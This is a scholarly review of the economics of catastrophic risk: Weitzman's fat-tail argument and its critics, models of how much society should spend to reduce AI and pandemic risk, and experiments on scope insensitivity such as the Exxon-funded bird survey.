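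To test the second condition, he collected falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and fitted a power law to the worst ones. In his simplified version of the theorem, the average becomes infinite only if η exceeds 1 plus the exponent of that power law. He estimated exponents from about 2.3 to 4.5. At an exponent of 3, η would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

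This is useful evidence about national disasters but weak evidence about global ones. A collapsing country can still import food and receive aid, which would not be possible in a global collapse. The record also contains no events near the floor, because no one would survive such an event to record it.

Nordhaus also objects that the theorem contains no policy, so it doesn't account for whether any available measure could prevent the worst outcomes. Some critics add that an infinite value for the first unit sent to the future doesn't justify sending everything, because further units are worth much less once a guaranteed minimum keeps future people from destitution.

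Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, replies that nobody can guarantee such a minimum in a climate catastrophe. A stockpile is even less use against extinction. Cutting emissions works differently, by making extreme warming less likely. Millner therefore writes a version of the theorem that includes policy. Suppose damage grows as temperature to the power γ, and the probability curve for temperature shrinks as temperature to the power −g. The average is finite only if:

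g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

Millner takes a value of 2 for both γ and g from a leading economic model and a simple climate model. With these values, the average is infinite when η exceeds 1.5. Cutting emissions can raise g and make the average finite if it thins the tail enough, but otherwise the theorem still holds.

### Pindyck on bounded utility

Pindyck (2011) argues in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* that marginal utility cannot sensibly grow without limit. If it has a maximum, its average is finite even when the tail is fat. He shows that a thin-tailed probability distribution can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

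In Weitzman's figures, the chance of at least 5°C of warming at 700 parts per million is 25% under the power law and 29% under the normal curve. If all warming above 5°C is equally bad, only this chance matters, and the normal curve justifies more prevention. If 10°C is far worse than 5°C, the power law justifies more, because it gives extreme warming a higher probability.

Pindyck's objection therefore refutes the infinite result and the claim that a fat tail always justifies more spending. It doesn't show that the right amount of spending is small, because that amount depends on where the limit lies.

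### Weitzman's reply

Weitzman's *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011) mainly argues that cost-benefit estimates for fat-tailed risks are fragile. He called infinity "a side show". Economists can remove it by limiting utility or cutting off the tail, but the value of prevention then depends on which limit or cutoff they choose, and they have little evidence to guide that choice.

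He also argued that doubt about the right curve should not lead people to split the difference. If one adviser tells a homeowner that fire insurance is unnecessary and an equally credible one calls it essential, the homeowner should not toss a coin. Someone who gives each of the two climate curves an even chance of being right should put the probability of 10°C at 0.7%, which is half the power-law figure and 10,000 times the normal one. This part of the reply is convincing and does not depend on infinite values, because even a modest chance that the tail is fat makes a thin-tailed estimate far too low.

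Weitzman (2013) conceded more in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, calling the infinite result "absurd" and treating the theorem as a "cautionary tale" against ignoring extremes. He accepted that how much fat tails matter in a particular case is an empirical question, and thought it very hard to answer because people have so little experience of extreme events.

### How bad is the worst outcome?

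Millner thinks only the criticism of the utility function holds up. He proposes a replacement function proportional to −(ν + C/η)^(1−η), for η above 1. If ν is above zero, both utility and marginal utility stay finite when consumption, C, reaches zero. In his example, raising ν from 0.001 to 1 lowers the value of a guaranteed future unit of consumption by a factor of about 100 million. Raising ν further has little effect.

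This helps only if ν is large enough. Conte and Kelly report that some estimates are far above 1 and others are negative, so Weitzman's complaint about fragility still partly holds.

Millner also uses a theorem by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky to argue that the exact bound on utility hardly matters for choosing between policies. When utility is bounded, outcomes with sufficiently small probabilities cannot reverse a choice. But how small the probabilities must be depends on the bound. If the worst outcome has a utility of minus one billion, a one-in-a-million chance of it contributes minus 1,000 to expected utility, which could easily decide the choice.

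Even if every individual's utility is bounded, adding people's preferences together can make total welfare infinitely low when a few people are extremely averse to risk. Their preferences can then determine the result for everyone. Millner therefore warns against inferring from low spending on asteroid defence that society places little value on avoiding catastrophe.

The standard formula also tracks average welfare, so a handful of starving survivors can score as badly as billions of them. Millner prefers a formula that multiplies the number of people by the amount by which their average welfare exceeds a chosen minimum. An empty world scores zero, so the loss from extinction is the good that people would otherwise have enjoyed. That loss is finite in any one period, though it can be very large if many generations would have followed.

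### What researchers have learned about real tails

Conte and Kelly find nothing in the evidence that contradicts a fat tail for climate sensitivity. They also know of no study that has tested whether the estimated probabilities decline exponentially or follow a power law. The effect on consumption is harder to estimate, because economists have almost no data on how economies perform after 7°C of warming.

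Better-recorded disasters often have fat tails. Conte and Kelly's examples include floods, wildfires, volcanic eruptions and the sizes of near-Earth asteroids. In their study of American hurricanes, the best-fitting normal curve implied that only 1% of storms would cause more than $31.1 billion in damage, but three of the last 71 did. When tails are fat, the worst event so far is a poor guide to how bad the next record-breaking one will be.

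They also find that a finite version of the argument can support the same policy as the infinite one. A leading model put the cost of a carbon-free economy at 7.4% of world output. Any calculation that justifies paying at least that much supports ending emissions, whether it justifies paying 10% or 99%. Other assumptions justify paying less. Costello and colleagues assumed that 11°C of warming would cost just 20% of output, and found that removing all climate damage was worth only 3% to 5% of consumption, whether they capped warming at 20°C or 50°C.

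Learning can reduce the need for early action. Conte and Kelly describe models in which a few decades of temperature readings thin the tail considerably, leaving time to change policy. They conclude that researchers now understand fairly well when fat tails should affect policy. Researchers have done much less work on how particular measures change the tail, or on several fat-tailed risks at once.

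### When fat tails lead to low spending

The theorem concerns how much prevention is worth, but does not explain why anyone would refuse to pay for it. A government that understood the full value could still leave other countries to pay. Fat tails explain low spending only where decision-makers rely on central estimates or thin-tailed probability distributions.

Weitzman points out that a standard damage formula in climate economics, extended to 10°C of warming, implies a loss of only 19% of world output. A loss of that size two centuries from now would be equivalent to cutting yearly growth from 2% to 1.9% over that period. A formula this mild makes catastrophe look unimportant whatever its probability. The formula's author designed it for small temperature changes, but Weitzman found that standard analyses typically let carbon dioxide approach 700 parts per million.

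Computer simulations can also miss the tail. A simulation that draws 1,000 random futures will leave out a 1-in-10,000 disaster about nine times out of ten. Analysts sometimes drop very small probabilities on purpose, treating them as statistically indistinguishable from zero.

These examples show that influential calculations neglected extreme outcomes, but not that those calculations determined anyone's budget. Where officials never estimated the risk at all, using the wrong probability distribution cannot be the reason for low spending. Some arguments for more prevention, such as Posner's, also don't depend on a fat tail.

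### Technologies with no accident record

Weitzman lists other dangers that might deserve the same analysis, including biotechnology, pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". He compares dangers by how much data people have (n) and how much they know beforehand (k). For asteroids, n is high because astronomers can study orbits and past impacts. For genetically modified crops, k is fairly high because evolution has already tried countless genetic changes and wild plants have survived the competition. For climate change, both n and k are low.

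For a new technology, n is close to zero, so the conclusion rests almost entirely on prior belief, and Weitzman's prior already has a fat tail. Millner notes that the principle of maximum entropy, another established way to represent ignorance, gives a prior that shrinks exponentially. The forecast then has a thin tail. Since two reasonable ways of representing ignorance lead to opposite results, the lack of an accident record cannot by itself show that a risk is fat-tailed.

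A mechanism that magnifies small differences is a better reason to expect a fat tail. In a simple climate model that Millner describes, warming from doubled carbon dioxide is about 1.2/(1 − f), where f is the strength of feedbacks such as melting ice. Warming is 3°C if f is 0.6, 6°C if f is 0.8 and 12°C if f is 0.9. The probability distribution for warming can therefore have a fat tail even if the distribution for f has a thin one.

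Epidemics have a similar structure. If each case causes R new cases on average and R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one person averages 1/(1 − R) cases. The average is 2 cases when R is 0.5 and 100 when R is 0.99. If R is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until too few people are left to infect.

An engineered pathogen or self-copying software could pose a fat-tailed risk even before any accident has happened. A machine that can injure only people near it has a limited worst case, however new it is. The risk from AI depends largely on whether failures can spread or compound before people stop them. Speed also matters, because learning and changing course works better against slow warming than against the sudden release of a pathogen.

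### Why the argument need not demand unlimited spending

Taken literally, the infinite result applies to every danger with an unlimited worst case, since no finite amount of evidence removes it. Weitzman himself asked whether the result would "freeze all progress".

With a floor under consumption, a bizarre disaster that nobody can rule out doesn't automatically deserve the same budget as a plausible one. For any fixed floor, enough data or theory can make outcomes near it so unlikely that they stop affecting the analysis. Asteroids are an example. Weitzman put the chance of a climate cataclysm in the next two centuries at about 1%, thousands of times the chance of being hit by an asteroid of the size that arrives once in 100 million years.

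Weitzman recommended judging each danger by a "rule of reason". This works well for asteroids, where there is plenty of evidence, but less well for new technologies, where n and k are both matters of opinion. He admitted that his own ranking, which put climate change first, might be "little more than raw intuition".

The 83% of consumption in Weitzman's example is the most that society would pay to remove the whole risk, not a budget. On the same assumptions, a programme that removed a fiftieth of the risk would be worth about 9% of consumption.

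Remedies can also carry fat-tailed risks. Weitzman mentions nuclear power, carbon dioxide escaping from underground storage, and geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the climate. Blocking a technology can also be dangerous if it would have protected people against some other disaster.

Weitzman advised finding out how fat the tail is and considering expensive measures if it is too fat. He wanted more research on extreme outcomes and less on refining central estimates, along with well-funded studies of emergency measures. Such research can be worth funding even while estimates of the value of full prevention range from a few percent of income to nearly all of it.

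## Calculations of how much spending is justified

A simpler method than Weitzman's is to ignore fat tails, assume a single probability that everyone dies, and value that risk the way governments value other risks of death. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, applies this method to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

### From Covid-19 to $100,000 per person

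Jones begins by comparing AI risk with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response by cutting back their economic activity. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI (the chance that it causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If giving up 4% of GDP was a reasonable response to Covid-19, a similar effort against AI risk might be reasonable too.

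Jones puts little weight on the comparison with Covid-19 and sees little evidence that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier model, he and two colleagues found that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44%. Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, objects that the deaths and costs of Covid-19 were much clearer than those of an AI catastrophe. He suggests climate change as another comparison. The United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on climate change, though its trends are more predictable than those of AI and its disasters are more concrete.

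The two dangers also differ in who gains from precautions. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025) points out that people who stayed home during the pandemic mainly reduced their own risk, and that governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. A country that prevents human extinction protects everyone else too. How much Americans gave up for their own safety is therefore weak evidence of how much they would pay for a global public good.

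Jones's second argument uses the value of a statistical life, which American agencies put at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spending that amount over two decades would take roughly 5% of GDP a year.

Like Weitzman's 83% of consumption, the $100,000 is an upper limit, not a budget. In Lashkari's slides, the best budget is this limit multiplied by the effectiveness of spending. If a 1% rise in spending lowers the risk by 0.01%, the best budget is 0.01 × 1% × $10 million, or about $1,000 per person. This is Parson's formula with *a* = 0.01.

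### Jones's model and its results

In the full model, a person divides income between consumption and prevention for T years. At the end, everyone dies with a probability that depends on how much people have spent on prevention. Survivors enjoy the rest of their lives. The best budget is again the one at which the last dollar is only just worth spending.

Let δ₀ be the risk with no prevention, φ the fraction of it that unlimited spending could remove, and s the share of GDP spent each year. Over the period, people spend sT years' worth of GDP in total. The risk that remains is:

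δ = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^(sT)]

Here ξ is the effectiveness of spending, defined as the fraction of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove.

In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. Spending a full year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones values the life of an average American aged about 40 at $10 million, and lowers this to $7.5 million because that person will be ten years older when the danger arrives. After discounting at 1% a year, a life is worth about 120 years of consumption. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

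| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| $5 million per life | 8.3% |
| $15 million per life | 20.2% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
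| One future generation, as large as today's, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including a risk between 0% and 2%, an effectiveness between 0 and 0.99, and a value per life between $5 million and $15 million. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

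The best budget is zero when even the first dollar of prevention brings less than a dollar of benefit. With the other baseline values unchanged, Jones's formula gives zero if the risk is below about 0.24%, if less than 12% of it is removable, or if spending a year's GDP would remove less than 15% of the removable part. The best budget rises steeply above these thresholds, reaching 5.9% of GDP when 20% of the risk is removable.

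### Ten years of protection for one year's cost

These budgets are too high because the model includes the protection from T years of spending but the cost of only one. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about 0.4 years of consumption at the value of life Jones uses. The mistake arises because Jones sets income for the whole ten-year period to 1 but measures the value of a life in years of income.

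A simple calculation without the model shows that spending a year's GDP would not be justified in the baseline. It would cost about $85,000 per person and reduce each person's risk of death by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000.

With a ten-year period, correcting the units has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The best baseline budget falls to zero, as does every other figure in the table except the last, which falls from 29.5% to 4.9%. The simulations use the same formula, so their average is too high as well.

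Large budgets can still be justified after the correction. With the other baseline values, some spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At 5%, the lower of the two survey medians, the best budget is 8.3% of GDP a year. A 1% risk could also justify substantial spending if prevention works better than Jones assumed. But his claim that a 1% risk justifies very large budgets even if prevention is fairly ineffective does not hold.

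### Other doubts about the inputs

Lashkari questions the survey estimates of the risk. People tend to misjudge small probabilities, and the wording of a question can change their answers. He also quotes critics who think the survey's questions reflect the worries of the people who wrote them. Bias in the estimates matters a great deal because the corrected model gives a budget of zero if the risk is 2% and a large budget if it is 5%.

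He also doubts that prevention is separate from AI development. Jones treats the path of AI as fixed and asks how much to spend on making it safer, but many proposed safety measures would also slow or redirect development. Their cost therefore includes any benefits of AI that are delayed or lost. The model also leaves out disasters that kill nobody, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power. Including them would raise the value of prevention.

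Lashkari also suggests allowing for people's dislike of unknown probabilities. A cautious planner might choose the policy that does best under the most pessimistic plausible assumptions. This kind of caution does not always favour spending more, because pessimism about the size of the risk would raise the budget but pessimism about whether prevention works would lower it.

Chevalier asks whether governments behave as though they value lives at $10 million when everyone is in danger. She puts the yearly chance that an asteroid destroys the United States, or a large part of it, at 2.4 in a million. She guesses that American planetary defence since 2015 has halved that chance. Over ten years, that saves about 4,000 American lives on average, for at most $3 billion. This spending implies a value of at most $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model.

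Chevalier considers several explanations: people may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, they may fail to grasp small probabilities, or countries may leave the work to others. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. Like Posner's shortcut, her calculation compares totals, but further spending may achieve less than the first $3 billion, which funded a successful asteroid deflection test in 2022. She accepts that this would raise the implied value, but still thinks spending is probably low.

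### Benefits to people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already calls for much more spending on prevention. Some other advocates of prevention rely mainly on longtermism, the view that improving the distant future deserves special priority. They argue that an enormous number of people may live later if humanity survives, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could be worth almost any sacrifice now. Shulman and Thornley think this argument is a poor guide for democratic governments, because many voters reject its premise and it would justify burdens that they would never accept.

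They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Assuming constant risk over the century, these imply a combined risk of about 1.85% per decade. Since at least five in nine people would die, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years.

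Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade. It includes vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. They judge that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then runs as follows:

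- A reduction of 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
- At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
- About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The package's benefits exceed its costs even if benefits to anyone else are left out. On Shulman and Thornley's preferred assumptions (a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. They add that, on the cautious assumptions, a measure costing $1 trillion for the same 0.1-point reduction would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

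Most of these inputs are standard government figures, and where there is a choice Shulman and Thornley take the less favourable one. But they defend the 0.1-point reduction in risk by imagining a great many worlds that fit what people now know, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This restates the estimate without giving evidence for it. The package would also fail the cost-benefit test if the true reduction were below about 0.06 points, so the cautious case has only a modest margin.

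The case for the pandemic measures is much stronger because it draws on experience of past pandemics. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost. Pandemics of that size have struck about once a century, so the measures need to prevent only one in five to achieve this reduction.

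The argument is much less informative about AI. Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs total about $320 billion, of which roughly $300 billion is for pandemic measures and at most $10 billion is for AI. Yet AI accounts for more than half of their initial risk estimate. Even if the whole calculation is correct, it does not show whether additional spending on AI safety is worthwhile.

### Large projects change one another's value

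Adding up separate calculations can also mislead. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society facing several disasters may be right not to prevent some of them, even if preventing each one would pass a cost-benefit test on its own.

In the simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption, so both would leave a quarter of it. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, now and at the future date. Considered alone, preventing either one is worth 40% of consumption, so both projects seem worthwhile.

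To compare the options, Martin and Pindyck use the standard utility formula with η = 2. Welfare is then −(1/C₀ + 1/C₁), where C₀ is consumption today and C₁ is consumption at the future date.

| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption today | Future consumption | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Preventing only one catastrophe is best, because paying for the first project leaves people poorer and makes a further sacrifice hurt more. The second project is then worth only 33% of what they have left, less than its 35% cost.

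Martin and Pindyck's general rule is that benefits add while costs multiply. In their full model, disasters arrive at random and can recur. Let w be the share of consumption that preventing a catastrophe is worth on its own, and τ the share it costs. They convert both into utility:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

The best group of projects has the highest value of (1 + the sum of the Bs) divided by the product of the (1 + K)s. If society is going to prevent catastrophe 1, it should also prevent catastrophe 2 only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁.

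Suppose η is 3, and preventing the first catastrophe is worth 60% of consumption. Preventing the second is worth 20% and costs 10%, but society still should not prevent it, because B₂/K₂ is 2.4, which is less than 1 + B₁, or 6.25. Starting with the worst catastrophe can also be a mistake. In one example with three catastrophes, the best choice is to prevent the two lesser ones but not the greatest.

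The result matters only when projects are, individually or together, large relative to the economy. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost a little over 0.1% of GDP a year, so it would barely affect the value of anything else, while a programme costing 8% or 16% of GDP would have a noticeable effect. Considering a danger in isolation can also make prevention look less valuable than it is. In the two-catastrophe example, preventing one catastrophe is worth 40% of consumption when the other exists but would be worth 33% if it did not, because people who expect to be poorer value each unit of consumption more.

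This applies to disasters that leave survivors. The opposite is true of extinction, because protecting people from one cause is worth less if another is likely to kill them soon afterwards.

### Does a greater danger weaken the case for prevention?

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) offers an explanation for low spending. People who think humanity may not survive have less reason to invest in the future, including in humanity's survival.

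Let m be a person's yearly risk of dying from ordinary causes and M the yearly risk of human extinction. A selfish person gives next year's consumption a weight of (1 − M)(1 − m) relative to this year's. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves, in a family of constant size, gives it a weight of 1 − M, because children replace the people who die from ordinary causes and only extinction reduces the weight. If such a person raises their estimate of M from zero to 1%, they value a benefit 50 years away about 40% less.

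Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater danger of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it, except when people believe that a preventive measure will work and therefore expect the risk to fall. But this exception covers every sensible preventive measure, since nobody would pay for one they expected to fail.

The effect of a greater danger depends on what the measure does. Suppose people also discount the future at 2% a year for other reasons. The future is then worth 1/(2% + M) years of present wellbeing. Under these assumptions:

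| Measure | Gain if M is 0.1% a year | Gain if M is 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the extinction risk | 1.2 years | 6.7 years |
| Removes 0.05 percentage points | 1.2 years | 0.6 years |

The paradox appears in the second row. A measure that removes a fixed amount of risk is worth less when more danger remains, but one that removes a fixed share is worth more when the danger is greater, at least while M is below the other 2%. Better AI safety methods might well remove a fixed share. Growiec and Prettner's mechanism is therefore real but too narrow to explain low spending in general. It also requires people to take extinction seriously, and Growiec and Prettner think most governments behave as if the risk were zero.

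### Dividing computing power

Computing power, like money, is a scarce resource in AI safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among research to make AI more capable (initially 50%), research to make it safer (5%) and service to customers (45%). At full speed, the company takes 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control during that period.

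The chance of catastrophe per month is:

[h + k × speed] × e^(−S)

The term h is the danger of having AI at a given level for a month, and k is the danger from each step to a higher level. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slower progress allows more time for safety knowledge to build up, but exposes people to the danger h for longer.

A regulator then lets customers lose 11.5% of their expected service over the 18 months, or about two months of average service. Spread evenly, this loss would allow the safety share to rise from 5% to almost 15%. Doing more of the extra safety work early is better, because early knowledge reduces all later danger. Gan finds that this early effort cuts a 75% probability of catastrophe to 51%, and a 25% probability to 14%.

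The two results are nearly the same finding. The total hazard over the period, H, falls by about half in both cases, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan built the lower-risk case by assuming that a pause would reduce hazard in the same proportion as in the higher-risk case, so the agreement between the results is not independent support.

The effectiveness of safety research is again an assumption. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that a stricter safety regime could cut the probability from 75% to 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause produces this reduction. In the model, half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power devoted to safety. Tripling that share therefore speeds up learning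 by only a little over a third. Gan presents the results as a conditional scenario, not as estimates of the real risk.

The model is more informative about where the computing power for safety research should come from. Taking it from capability research delays the finished system, and so delays when customers can use the computing power that capability research no longer needs. If customers could use all of that power, they should give up some service now for safety research. If they could use none of it, taking power from capability research would reduce danger with less sacrifice. But if safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, power taken from capability research would reduce danger by less than the same amount taken from customers, because the longer exposure to danger would outweigh the extra learning.

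### The price of saving a life

A common unit shows how far apart the assumptions about effectiveness are. Dividing the cost of each effort by the number of American lives it saves on average gives:

| Effort | Cost per American life saved |
|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley's package, preferred estimate (0.5 points) | $0.4 million |
| Asteroid defence since 2015, from Chevalier's figures | $0.75 million |
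| Shulman and Thornley's package, cautious estimate (0.1 points) | $2.2 million |
| Reducing AI risk with one year's GDP, Jones's baseline | $34 million |

American agencies value a life at roughly $7 million to $12 million, a range of less than a factor of two, while the estimated costs of reducing catastrophic risk differ by a factor of about 80. Some of that gap may be real, because the estimates cover different dangers and very different amounts of money, and early spending usually achieves more than later spending. But none of the estimates comes from measuring how much a catastrophic risk fell after someone spent money on reducing it.

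Officials can evaluate an ordinary safety rule by comparing deaths before and after it takes effect. For catastrophes, they can at best measure intermediate steps, such as the share of large asteroids that astronomers have found or the time it takes to detect an outbreak. Estimating how much progress on these steps changes the probability of disaster takes judgement, and for AI, people disagree even about which intermediate measures are useful.

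These calculations can provide a benchmark for how much a budget must achieve to be worth its cost. In slides for an August 2025 talk, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year, on reducing AI risk. Over ten years, that is $1 trillion, or about $2,900 per American. At $7.5 million per life, the programme breaks even if it lowers each person's risk of death by about 0.04 percentage points. On Jones's baseline assumption about effectiveness, that reduction would cost around $3.5 trillion, so the programme would not be worth funding. At the price implied by Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate, the same reduction would cost less than $300 billion.

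## Experiments on valuing large losses and paying for shared protection

Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, multiplies the number of lives at risk by a fixed price per life. By this method, preventing a disaster that kills 100 times as many people is worth 100 times as much. People seldom reason this way when researchers ask what they would pay. They often would pay little more to prevent a much larger loss than a small one, which economists and psychologists call *scope insensitivity*.

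Even people who value protection highly may leave others to pay for it. Researchers study this with group games in which players lose real money unless the group contributes enough.

### The bird survey

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Exxon expected the government to estimate the damage partly by *contingent valuation*, which means surveying people about what they would pay for something that has no market price. According to the Congressional Research Service report *Natural Resources*, the method estimates the value people place on certain goods simply because those goods exist. Exxon hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to test whether the method worked.

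Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, surveyed shoppers at two malls in Georgia about waterfowl that die after landing in ponds of waste oil. The questionnaire proposed a federal rule requiring owners to cover the ponds with wire nets, which would slightly raise the price of most goods. Each shopper was told that the nets would save either about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year. About 400 people completed each version.

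| Birds saved each year | Average payment | Median payment | Average payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

The differences between the versions were not statistically significant, but the answers varied so widely that the survey could have missed a modest increase. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that people might really have been willing to pay up to $37 more for 200,000 birds than for 2,000. Even that would be an increase of less than 50% for 100 times as many birds.

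The averages leave out 29% of the responses, mostly from people who gave no number or who refused to pay because they objected to the question. Desvousges and colleagues tried other ways of screening the data and got much the same result. A companion survey compared a programme against small oil spills with one against all spills and also found little difference.

Exxon stood to gain if the method looked unreliable. The researchers wrote that the company did not influence their choice of topics or how they ran the studies, and Desvousges later recalled that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. Random assignment also makes an accidental flat result unlikely, although the survey's wording may have contributed to it.

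Scope insensitivity leads people to offer too little to prevent large losses relative to small ones, but it doesn't show whether the total they offer is too low. The United States had about 94 million households in 1991. If all of them had paid the average amounts, they would have spent $3.8 million per bird in the smallest version and $41,000 per bird in the largest, and both figures look far too high.

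### How defenders of such surveys reply

In 1993 a panel of experts advising the US government recommended that surveys used to value natural resources pass a scope test, in which separate groups of people should offer more money when the damage is greater. Defenders of this survey method, called contingent valuation, reply to the bird survey that many other studies do find this pattern, that poor design can hide it, and that it can be reasonable to pay less for each additional unit.

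The bird survey has at least one design problem of this kind. The questionnaire also gave the deaths as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on that migration route. It described 2,000 deaths as "much less than 1 percent", 20,000 as "less than 1 percent" and 200,000 as "about 2 percent". A respondent who paid attention to the percentages would have seen almost no difference between the first two versions and only a small one between those and the third.

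Kevin Boyle, who worked on the study, added another criticism in a foreword to the 2010 edition. Each shopper saw only one number, whereas buyers in a market can compare the alternatives before deciding what an improvement is worth. Economists have since moved towards *choice experiments*, which ask each person to compare several options that differ in price and amount of damage. Boyle cites a study by Foster and Mourato in which answers were more sensitive to size in this format than in an ordinary survey. But he also cites evidence that choice experiments may lead people to overstate what they would pay by more than older methods do. A review of 28 studies that compared hypothetical payments with real ones had already found a median overstatement of 35%.

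Diminishing value is the best argument that the shoppers' answers were reasonable. Someone who mainly wants waterfowl to survive as a population has little reason to pay much more in the largest version, because about 98% of the birds on the route were safe from the ponds. A limited budget is a less convincing explanation, because an average payment of $88 is about 0.25% of a $35,000 income, so most households could have offered more.

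These replies make the bird survey weak evidence about how people value human lives. A duck population can recover from losing 200,000 birds, but that doesn't bring back the dead birds, and most people care more about individuals when the victims are human. The survey is better evidence that people have trouble turning a single large number into an amount of money when they have nothing to compare it with.

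### Valuing each further life

Slovic (2007), a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, argues in *If I look at the mass I will never act* that people respond to deaths much as they perceive light. In some experiments, a lamp has to give off four times as much light before people judge it to be twice as bright. If feelings about deaths follow the same pattern, the first death matters a great deal and each further one adds less.

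The pattern would distort choices between disasters. Suppose one disaster would kill 1 million people and has a 1% annual chance of happening, while another would kill 100 million and has a 0.1% chance. The second kills ten times as many people on average (100,000 a year instead of 10,000). But someone whose concern grows with the square root of the number of deaths would consider it only ten times as bad if it happened. Since it is also a tenth as likely, that person would pay the same to prevent either. Nobody has established that the square root is the right rule for deaths, and payments in the bird survey rose much less than that rule implies, since it would have raised the average from $80 to $800.

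Slovic also describes a reasonable argument for the opposite view, that each additional death might deserve more weight than the last because very large losses can destroy a community's ability to function.

Several of the experiments behind Slovic's argument concern proportions. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When the disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000. When it threatened 290,000, the median was 100,000. Slovic concludes that respondents valued saving 9,000 lives in the smaller group more than saving ten times as many in the larger one. They may instead have been judging how good the institute was. Saving 9,000 of 290,000 people may have looked like poor work if they assumed a better institute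 could save more with the same money.

In another experiment, college students rated their support for new airport safety equipment on a scale from 0 to 20. Students who read that it would save 98% of 150 people at risk supported it more strongly than students who read that it would save 150 people, and so did students who read that it would save 85% of the 150. A percentage close to 100 is easier to recognize as good than a number of lives with nothing to compare it with.

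Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated two of the 1997 experiments on proportions with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain, and got mixed results. In two attempts at one experiment, people preferred to save a larger share of those at risk, as in the original. In all three attempts at the other, people preferred to save the smaller share. The researchers did not repeat the $10 million grant question. They suggest several possible reasons for the conflict, including whether people evaluate the options together or separately. Proportions clearly affect people's answers, but the direction of the effect varies too much to support a general law.

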